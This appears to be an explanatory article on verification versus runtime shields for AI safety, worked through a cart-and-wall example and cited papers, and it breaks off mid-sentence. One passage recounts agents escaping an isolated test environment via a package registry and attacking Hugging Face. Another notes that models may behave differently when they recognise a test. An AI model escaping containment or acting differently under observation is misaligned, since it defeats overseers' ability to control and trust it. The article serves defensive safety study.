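# Verification and control in AI safety: certifying a finished system or guaranteeing each step

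## What is to be guaranteed, and the two ways to guarantee it

Verification and control are two ways to guarantee that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will not cause a specified harm. In verification, someone examines the finished system's code, learned parameters or test results and certifies that everything the system will ever do is acceptable. In control, a component between the system and the world checks each proposed action and allows only those that keep the situation safe, regardless of which system proposes them.

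Both approaches have precedents outside AI. The seL4 operating-system kernel comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cited it as a sign of how far verification had come. A pressure relief valve takes the other approach, opening at a set threshold whatever caused the pressure to rise. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes the valve as a pattern for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools rather than only answering questions. Some of the actions agents take, such as wiring a payment or deleting a database, are irreversible.

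### States, runs and bad events

A toy example introduces most of the vocabulary. A cart is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v, where both are whole numbers. At each step, a driver changes v by +1, 0 or −1 (v never falls below 0), and the cart then moves v units closer to the wall. A failure occurs if d falls below 0.

A *state* is everything about a system and its surroundings that the analysis tracks at one moment. For the cart, it is the pair (d, v). Distance alone is not enough, because a cart at (1, 0) is parked, while a cart at (1, 3) will crash. Even with the brake on, the second cart moves 2 units in the next step. Choosing what to include in the state is harder for an AI agent, because its next action may depend on everything it has read so far. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace that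 transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether an irreversible call has already run. They assume that, given these facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript does not help predict the next state.

A *transition* is one move from a state to the next. The *world model* is the mathematical description of which states can follow from each state and action, and for the cart it is two lines of arithmetic. If the driver's command is a, then

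v′ = max(0, v + a) and d′ = d − v′.

On a wet track, where the brake sometimes fails, the model would have to list two possible successors for the command −1. A *run* is a sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by a single transition.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated two kinds of requirement on runs. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property as a set P of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs lie in P. The set is a safety property when every run outside it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. With σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ:

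if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

So any violation of a safety property happens at a specific moment. The cart crashes at the first state with d below 0, and nothing afterwards undoes the crash. "The cart eventually moves" is a liveness property. No finite observation can refute it, because however long the cart has stood still, it may still move later.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a requirement such as "the cart never crashes", the liveness part is trivial, so a ban on bad events captures the whole requirement. But people usually also want a system to get something done, and no ban on bad events can require that, because a cart that never moves is still safe. Gopinath (2026) raises the same objection about AI in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, arguing that an upper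 bound on permitted behaviour admits a system that refuses every useful task. Gopinath proposes adding a lower bound, a set of behaviours that the system must remain able to produce.

The *safety specification* formally defines which states or histories count as harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so every balance below that line is a failure state. The specification concerns the balance, not the words the assistant produces. Other rules concern histories, for instance that an agent must not send email after reading a confidential file. Recording in the state whether the agent has read the file turns this into a rule about states and actions. A wrong specification undermines either kind of guarantee. Russell and colleagues recall the example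 of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

### Two claims about the same cart

Suppose the driver is a program that speeds the cart up to 3, holds that speed, and brakes once the distance is 4 or less. In tests from a standing start at distances 9, 10, 12 and 13, the cart stops in time. It crashes if it starts at 8 or 11.

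The verification claim is that every run of this system is acceptable:

for every run σ that this driver can produce in the world model, σ ∈ P.

The claim concerns one driver and all of its runs. It is false for this driver, even though the driver passed four tests. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, make the general point using the logical form of safety, which is the statement that no violation exists. A single crash refutes that statement, but no finite list of passed tests can establish it while untested cases remain. Establishing it then requires a proof.

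The control claim leaves the driver out. It is that no permitted transition leaves the *safe set*, the states from which some available course of action avoids failure for all time. (Control theorists call the largest such set the viability kernel.) In full:

for every state s in the safe set and every action permitted in s, every state that can follow is in the safe set, and at least one action is permitted in s.

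In the run that starts at distance 8, the cart is at (5, 2) after two steps. The driver then speeds up, which leads to (2, 3). This state still meets the specification, since d is 2, but even the hardest braking from there gives (0, 2) and then (−1, 1). Speeding up at (5, 2) made the crash unavoidable two steps before it happened. A *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action, would refuse that command and substitute a *fallback*, an action known in advance to keep the state in the safe set. Here the fallback is to brake.

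Some action must always be permitted, since refusing to act can itself cause an accident. This requirement is easy to overlook because refusal looks cautious. Pandya and colleagues describe an agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer a car towards safety as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. In the cart example, a shield at (4, 3) that merely ignores the driver and leaves the speed alone takes the cart to (1, 3), which is hopeless, though braking at (4, 3) would have saved it.

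Both claims are conditional. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A control theorem has the same form, but it keeps only the assumptions about the track and drops those about the driver.

### From one step to every run

Mathematical induction can extend a fact about single steps to runs of any length. The argument uses an *invariant*, which is a condition on states that holds at the start, survives every transition and rules out the bad event. Suppose a system has an invariant but some run reaches the bad event. Then the condition fails somewhere on that run, so there is a first state where it fails. This cannot be the initial state, so a transition must have led to it from a state where the condition held. That contradicts the requirement that the condition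 survive every transition, so no run, however long, reaches the bad event.

A deliberately cautious rule for the cart is that the driver may never exceed speed 1 and may move only if d is at least 1. The invariant is that d is at least 0 and v is at most 1.

- At the start, say (10, 0), it holds.
- If the next speed is 0, the distance stays as it was. If the next speed is 1, the rule required d to be at least 1, so the new distance is at least 0. Either way the condition survives.
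- It rules out d below 0 by its own wording.

Speed 0 is always one command away, so the driver always has a permitted move. That completes the proof, which covers a careful driver, a random one and one that is trying to crash. Three commands at each of twenty steps make about 3.5 billion command sequences, but the proof required checking only two cases.

The rule takes ten steps to bring the cart to the wall when six would be enough. A better shield needs the whole safe set, and computing that set belongs with the methods for constraining transitions. Finding an invariant also takes more than restating the specification. The obvious candidate, "d is at least 0", fails once drivers may go faster, because it holds at (1, 3) but at none of that state's successors. A workable invariant has to exclude states from which failure is unavoidable as well as states that have already failed.

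Lamport ran into the same problem with his own example, a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and a consumer that takes them out. The number of messages in the buffer, n, must stay between 0 and b. To prove this, he attached a stronger assertion to each point of the two programs, tying n to the counters the programs use. He then showed that the initial state satisfies these assertions and that every execution step preserves them, and the bound on n followed. He worked this way because processes that run side by side can interleave in so many orders that exhaustive testing is impossible.

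### Who has argued for guarantees step by step

The idea of building a system around its invariants, instead of finding them afterwards, goes back at least to the 1980s. Gopinath describes IC*, a 1988 model of computation in which invariants determine which changes of state may occur. A valid initial state and justified transitions therefore amount to an inductive proof that the whole history is valid. Gopinath's 2026 paper applies this to teams of AI agents, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and he acknowledges that someone must still show that a real implementation matches the model. Steve Omohundro's scaffolding proposal applies a similar idea to successive generations of AI systems. Pandya and colleagues, who come from robotics, argue that the safety of agents is a sequential decision problem, because harm arises from a course of actions and their consequences and seldom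 from one output.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) makes the fullest case for formal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through feedback. Perrier finds two gaps in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the research reports observations about particular models in a form that is hard to generalise or compare. It also lacks a clear map of where in a system each safeguard acts and how safeguards interfere with one another. Perrier's map is the Alignment Control Stack, whose ten layers run from physical hardware through training and model outputs to interacting agents and public governance. Each layer has its own state variables, measurements and means of intervention.

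Perrier works through a toy case that joins two layers. During training, a model's parameters w change by w₍t+1₎ = w₍t₎ − u₍t₎ + ξ₍t₎, where u is the update the optimiser applies and ξ is random noise. A safety score, such as a measure of toxicity, depends on the parameters through y₍t₎ = cᵀw₍t₎ + ν₍t₎, where ν is more noise. Standard control theory then gives a feedback rule for the updates and a Kalman filter, which estimates hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Together they minimise the expected penalty for deviating from the target.

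That differs from an invariant, because a score that is close to its target on average can still cross the threshold at any step, and with Gaussian noise it has some chance of doing so at every step. Perrier accepts this, and prefers high-probability bounds to absolute guarantees as more practical for systems as random as language models. The induction still works, but the possible failures add up. If each step fails with probability at most p, then the probability of a failure somewhere in T steps is at most T × p. With a one-in-a-million chance per step, the bound is one in a thousand over a thousand steps, but over a million steps it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

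Perrier also responds to the criticism that models with billions of parameters are too complex for control theory, arguing that stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain, high-dimensional systems and that approximate models still give useful bounds. Critics also object that any formal objective invites gaming. Perrier replies that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that worst-case techniques can allow for it. The reply about complexity seems weaker. Nobody doubted that control theory could handle a linear system with Gaussian noise, and having methods for uncertain systems does not give us a usable model of how a language model affects the world.

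Perrier does not compare control with verification, and no single text seems to be devoted to that comparison. Baheri and Wei come closest, observing that an operator who swaps one model for another must redo any proof about the old model's policy, whereas a shield's certificate applies to the interface and covers every controller behind it. In their experiments, seven different controllers, six of them built on open-weights language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with the same filter in place. Moon and Varshney sort safety methods by whether they act on the AI or on the software layer around it, and argue that only a proof about the layer covers every action the AI could output. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) contrasts one fixed verifier for all behaviour with a separate proof attached to each decision. Melo, Máximo and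 colleagues (2024) propose guaranteeing alignment during construction, by building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) separates the question of whether a fixed system is safe from the question of whether safety survives the system's next self-modification, and argues that no algorithm can answer either in general. The paper is right that if a "step" may replace one arbitrary program with another, judging the step is as hard as judging the program. Dividing a run into steps therefore doesn't make the steps easy to judge. Control has an advantage because a shield may refuse any step it cannot show to be safe, including many that would have been harmless. Gumbau Mezquita counts shielding among the strategies that give up some generality, speed or exactness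 in exchange for an easier task.

### Other senses of "control", and the overlap

"Control" here has a different meaning from "AI control", the research field on how to get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. It also differs slightly from the sense used by Russell and colleagues, who mean that people can still intervene in a system after it has begun to operate.

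A more serious difficulty is that the two framings overlap, because a shield is itself software that someone has to verify. For example, Moon and Varshney modeled PocketFlow, a small framework through which language models call tools, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represented the AI as a procedure with an empty body, so the checker must allow for it returning any action. They then proved, by induction over steps, that the framework emits only effects that comply with the policy. This is verification in the full sense, but of a short conventional program, and the proof does not use the AI's learned parameters.

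Whether a safeguard counts as verification or control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as justifying that a system meets its specification, and control as monitoring and intervening once the system exists. It adds that an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons changes category depending on whether one counts the filter as part of the system.

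Drawing the boundary differently still leaves the work of showing that the agent cannot get around it. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment through the package registry, the only part of it connected to the internet. Some 700 agents went on to attack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Even a proof of a shield's own code would not by itself rule out such an escape, because the proof covers only what passes through the shield. Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes that every route by which the agent can affect the world runs through the verified layer, a requirement known in computer security as *complete mediation*. Their theorem does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware beneath that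 layer.

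## How to certify a finished system, and where certification fails

### Testing

Testing gives the weakest certificate, but it works on anything that runs. Suppose a system fails with some unknown probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives

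p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A thousand trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million such trials. Run one after another at a minute each, those trials would take almost six years, and strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever someone changes the system. Even then, an agent that takes a million actions a day could meet the one-in-a-million bound and still fail about once a day.

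The bound also holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. The cart's driver, which brakes only at distance 4 or less, crashes from a standing start at 8, 11, 14 and every third distance after that, because it then arrives at distance 2 at its full speed of 3. A tester who picks starting distances at random would find this almost at once, but one who picks only among 9, 10, 12 and 13 could run three million trials without a failure. The resulting bound would be true for those four distances but would not apply to 11. With AI systems, the gap between test conditions and actual use is usually wider, because an attacker looks for inputs that fail instead of drawing them at random, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. More trials of the same sort do not help with either problem.

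Kang and Kim compare a system that has passed every test, but has no proof behind it, to a lucky guesser. Their definition of assurance has no degrees, so three million clean trials give no more assurance about the next input than three. This seems too strict when future conditions resemble the test conditions, because the results then help predict how the system will perform, but it is about right when someone is searching for an input that makes the system fail.

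### Proofs about neural networks

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. The usual condition is robustness. For example, the set might contain every image that can be made from one photograph of a stop sign by changing each pixel by up to some small amount, and the verifier tries to prove that the network still ranks "stop sign" highest for all of them. Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but it does not cover a different photograph of the same sign.

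*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with 300 units each. One property it checked was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the condition. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

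Katz and colleagues proved that no method avoids this difficulty in every case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The question of whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. It is in NP because the on–off pattern of a violating input is a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. It is as hard as anything in NP because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU handles that condition:

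y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

Here y is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so two more ReLUs per variable compute |x − ½|, which equals ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. We then ask the verifier whether some input makes every y equal 1 and every |x − ½| equal ½. The answer is yes exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast.

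This is a result about the worst case, and verifiers do much better on many real networks. They first compute rough bounds on each unit and split into on and off cases only where the bounds are too loose. Take the two-unit network

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and suppose we want to prove that y never falls below −0.5. Separately, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which shows only that y is at least −1. Splitting at x = 1 settles it. Below 1 the second unit is off and y = x. Above 1 both are on and y = 1.

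Methods of this kind have scaled far beyond 300 units. The 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Parameter counts somewhat overstate this progress, because if the set of inputs is small enough, most units stay either on or off across the whole set, however large the network is. The largest language models also have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16.

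For language models, though, the harder problem is specifying what to prove. "Ranks stop sign highest" is a statement about a few output numbers, but nobody has a formula that picks out the harmful texts from all possible texts. Whether an agent's command does harm also depends on the machine it runs on, which the network's weights do not describe.

### Proofs about programs

Conventional software is easier to verify, because a programmer wrote it for reasons that a proof can follow. If the cart's driver brakes at distance 5 instead of 4, the cart becomes safe from every starting distance. The invariant is that the speed is at most 3 and that braking from now on would stop the cart in time.

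A parked cart satisfies this condition. If the distance is 6 or more, the next step covers at most 3 units and leaves at least 3, which is enough because braking from speed 3 takes 2 + 1 = 3 units. If the distance is 5 or less, the driver brakes, and if braking was going to stop the cart in time before this step, continuing to brake still will. This proves the verification claim for infinitely many starting distances, but only for this driver. The proof fails for the driver that brakes at 4.

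Proving things about real programs has taken a lot of work. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this even if they write nonsense, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that experts can verify separately.

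Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a large trial of the approach. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem had the language model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

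A fuzz test contains most of a specification. It has an entry point that passes bytes to the library and an expectation that the program will handle them without failing. The researchers turned that expectation into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks. The core of Rocq, a proof checker, checked the proofs.

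Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical binary as 18,000 machine instructions with 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the same amount of code, though this matters little if nobody has to read them.

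The work also turned up bugs, since a proof attempt gets stuck where the program is wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the repaired version, not the one already installed on people's machines. Claude could not complete proofs for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

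The theorem treats each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed memory budget, so it does not show that the libraries are safe in general. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux process running an x86 binary built with the standard C library. Both projects verify compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

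The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a compression library that exited normally but returned the wrong file would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes this class of error, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude went further for one program, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib meets RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. This was possible because a written specification already existed.

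Without such a standard, someone has to write the specification, and mistakes are more common than one might expect. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks in which AI systems write programs and prove them correct in Lean. It found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the tasks, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted.

Software around the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the proved code had no memory errors across 105 million executions, and the two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. This is a good result for the proofs, but they don't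 protect users from attacks through the runtime.

Claude wrote the proofs, but none of these theorems is about Claude, and its reliability did not matter because the checker verified the proofs. The same method could prove that the software running a language model multiplies its matrices without crashing, but that proof would not show whether the model's text helps someone build a weapon.

### Why no procedure works for every program

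Perhaps a sufficiently clever verifier could take any program at all, including one that runs an AI model, and work out whether it is safe. Computability theory rules this out. Write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has caused a violation". Anyone can check a single case by running P for s steps. Then

P is unsafe if Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and s, and safe otherwise.

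Trying every pair of x and s in turn will eventually find a violation if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and its results so far never rule out a violation in the next pair.

A verifier might do better by analysing the code instead of running it, but no analysis can succeed for all programs. Kang and Kim show this using the halting problem. For any program M, we can build a new program that first simulates M, doing nothing else, and then drives the cart into the wall if M halts. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a procedure that sorted every program into safe and unsafe would also determine, for every M, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

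The argument assumes that some program violates the specification, and that running a harmless simulation first neither causes nor prevents the violation. Most bans on bad events satisfy both assumptions. A ban with a deadline, such as "no crash within the first thousand steps", fails the second, because a long simulation pushes the crash past the deadline. Whether a program obeys such a ban is decidable, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in a thousand steps.

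Many accounts instead use Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning any property that some computable functions have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita applies it to AI by defining alignment as a set of computable functions. Kang and Kim avoid it because it covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, while an escape from a test environment happens during the run. Two programs can return the same answers even though one of them deletes a file while running. The halting reduction also covers such actions.

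Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give a version that needs no simulation. Let A be a verifier that never makes a false claim but may output "don't know", and call a program "well-behaved" if it always stops. They construct a program that passes its own code to A, then loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops at once otherwise.

An accurate A cannot output "well-behaved", because the program would then loop and the output would be false. So the program stops, which makes it well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove this in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to other properties, including some relevant to safety.

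They conclude that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot reason at human level. This depends heavily on their definition, which puts a system below human level if a person can provably solve even one problem that the system cannot. The program is built to defeat one particular verifier, and a second verifier that assumes A is accurate could certify it. Even so, every accurate verifier has to abstain on some programs that are in fact fine.

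AI systems are now good at finding exploits, but a system can still be unsafe when a strong model attacks it and finds nothing. Kang and Kim prove that a better search does not remove this limit. They model the attacker as a program that proposes candidate inputs in some order, a checker that runs each one, and a budget that can depend on the target. Any violation this search reports is real, but whatever the order and budget, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which it reports none.

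A search with a limited budget is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list them in a table, and the search and the table together would sort every program correctly, which is impossible. Removing the budget doesn't help, because the search then runs forever on every safe program. Using a model trained on every known exploit changes which candidates the search tries first. The search then finds more violations within the same budget, but finding none still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

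The theorem does not establish how often a failed attack misses a real flaw in the programs people write, because the infinitely many exceptions could all be contrived. A strong attacker's failure is still statistical evidence, like a clean test record, and its strength depends on what the attacker tried.

Strictly, none of this applies to real computers, whose memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary laptop has over a hundred billion bits. Kang and Kim infer that finiteness makes no practical difference to a defender, who can examine only a small part of the states. They are right about exhaustive checking, but the obstacle for a real machine is then the amount of work rather than logical impossibility, and the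 work a proof takes depends a great deal on the program's design.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability means that no single procedure can verify every program. A particular program can still have a proof, and Kang and Kim call the contrary view a misreading. For example, there are proofs for the driver that brakes at 5 and for the 239 entry points.

A search for a safety proof can still fail, and there is no rule for when to give up. An unsafe program has no proof of safety. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some safe programs have none either, at least within a given formal theory. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a further barrier to certifying AI.

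Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and crashes the cart it controls if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the program is safe, but nobody can prove this from those axioms, because that would amount to using the axioms to prove their own consistency. Verification therefore has a real gap in principle, but engineers don't need to ship that program.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* claims a limit that would matter more. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x be a record of one input, one output and the policy, and let P(x) mean that x complies with the policy. The paper proves that a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search through all proofs, find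 the first such statement and print its x. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to write down n, so it would be much shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

The proof is correct, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. The difficulty comes entirely from proving K(x) > n, which is hard even without a policy. Proving P(x) alone may be trivial. For example, if the policy is "the speed is at most 1", a checker can read the speed from the record and compare it with 1, however random the rest of the record is.

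So the theorems still allow proofs for many systems, and whether a system has one depends on whether it was designed to. Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for the proof afterwards. A programmer can choose simple loops and explicit bounds, or write only programs that a conservative checker approves.

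To train a neural network, an optimiser adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and no one builds in an invariant that a later proof could use. Certification of present-day AI fails more for this reason than because of Turing's theorem. For many language models, the theorem we would want to prove is probably false anyway, since people keep finding prompts that make the models misbehave.

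### Restricting AI to systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment once it is built, so they would build systems only from operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to halt, meaning that it must reach a final state after finitely many steps. In Gumbau Mezquita's summary of the argument, a checker can exhaustively examine a machine that is guaranteed to halt over a finite domain.

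Safety is undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program M, we can build a program that reads a number x, simulates M for x steps, crashes the cart if M has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This program halts on every input, but it is unsafe exactly when M halts, so deciding whether it is safe would decide whether M halts. If the domain is also finite, an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but the domain can still be far too large to check. An AI system that halts can also do damage before it stops.

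The constructive half of the proposal is sounder, but it needs a proof that combining operations preserves the property. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other leaks the file.

In his reply about the finite domain, Gumbau Mezquita grants that one finite configuration can be checked in principle. But he says a general AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever configuration its self-modification produces next, and he takes that to mean all finite configurations. On that reading, Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) rules out the guarantee. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists". A checker can test a first-order statement against any one finite structure, but no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

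The proof again reduces from the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a statement describing a complete, halting run of M, so that some finite structure satisfies the statement exactly when M halts. He adds that checking even a single finite structure is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. He concludes that no verifier can always be right, always answer and always be fast at once.

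This result holds for universal verifiers, but it is a weaker answer to Melo and colleagues than it appears, for the same reason that undecidability does not rule out a proof about one program. Their developers need only one proof about the family of systems that their construction rules can produce, not an algorithm that settles every statement about every finite structure. The reply does apply to a system that can rewrite itself without following those rules. Neither side offers a way to certify the models that companies have already trained, which nobody assembled from proved parts.

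A shield around those models removes the need to certify them, but Kang and Kim point out that complete mediation also needs a proof, because it is a claim about every path. That proof is easier to get because engineers can write a small shield with few paths and design it around an invariant. If they can list every path, they can check each one.

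## How to constrain each transition

A shield has to know which states are safe before it can judge an action. If there are finitely many states, a short procedure finds the safe ones:

1. List the failure states and remove them.
2. Go through the states that are left, and remove any state from which every action can lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass removes nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every state that can follow it is in this set. Every state in the set has at least one such action, because step 2 removed the states that had none.

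### The cart's safe set

In the cart example from the first section, the state (d, v) gives the cart's distance from the wall and its speed. If the cart is never more than 12 units away and its top speed is 4, there are 65 states in which it has not crashed. Braking leaves the cart slower and farther from the wall than any other command would, so the procedure only has to check braking. For each speed, the table shows the shortest distance that survives each pass of step 2.

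| Speed | Before pass 1 | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Pass 1 removes six states. One is (0, 2), where braking cuts the speed to 1 and the cart still hits the wall. Pass 2 removes three more, and pass 3 removes only (5, 4). Pass 4 removes nothing, so the procedure stops with 55 safe states.

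At (5, 4) the cart has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Braking takes it to (2, 3), then (0, 2), then (−1, 1). The crash comes at the third step, so the state survived two passes but not three. In general, if a state survives k passes, the driver can avoid a crash for at least k more steps from that state.

The last column follows a formula. Braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units, so a state is safe exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Applying this test to the next state gives the shield's rule for each command:

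- braking is allowed if d ≥ v(v − 1)/2
- keeping the same speed is allowed if d ≥ v(v + 1)/2
- speeding up is allowed if d ≥ (v + 1)(v + 2)/2

At speed 3 these distances are 3, 6 and 10. So at (9, 3) the shield blocks the command to speed up, because it leads to (5, 4), where the cart can no longer stop before the wall. At (10, 3) it allows the same command, which leads to (6, 4), where braking still stops the cart exactly at the wall.

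This shield allows the speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, which cover ten units in six steps. The cautious rule in the first section needed ten steps to cover the same distance.

### The largest set that works

In mathematical terms, the procedure computes a *greatest fixed point*. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the system takes action a in state s. For any set of states X, define

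F(X) = {s : s is not a failure state, and Post(s, a) ⊆ X for some action a}.

The procedure starts with X₀, the set of all states, and computes X₁ = F(X₀), X₂ = F(X₁) and so on. Each set lies inside the one before it, so with finitely many states the sequence eventually reaches a fixed point of F, a set S with F(S) = S.

No shield can do better than S, because S contains every set Y in which a shield could keep the system forever. Every state in such a Y has an action that stays in Y, so Y ⊆ F(Y). Y lies inside X₀, which contains every state. If Y lies inside Xₖ, then Y ⊆ F(Y) ⊆ F(Xₖ) = Xₖ₊₁. By induction, Y lies inside S. (The word "greatest" is necessary because the empty set is also a fixed point, though a useless one.) *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) states the same fact in terms of runs: a run can stay in S indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within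 finite time.

The procedure is certain to stop only because the cart has finitely many states. Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so engineers need other ways to find the safe states. Algebra is enough for simple systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works out the case of a car that can slow by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 units of distance, so the safe states are those with d ≥ v²/2. The cart needs slightly less, v²/2 − v/2, because it slows down before it moves.

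Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, add a reaction time and a disturbance. Their car makes a decision at least every T seconds, accelerates at A and brakes at B, and a disturbance of up to D can push it forward at any moment. It may accelerate only if it could still stop after T seconds of the worst case:

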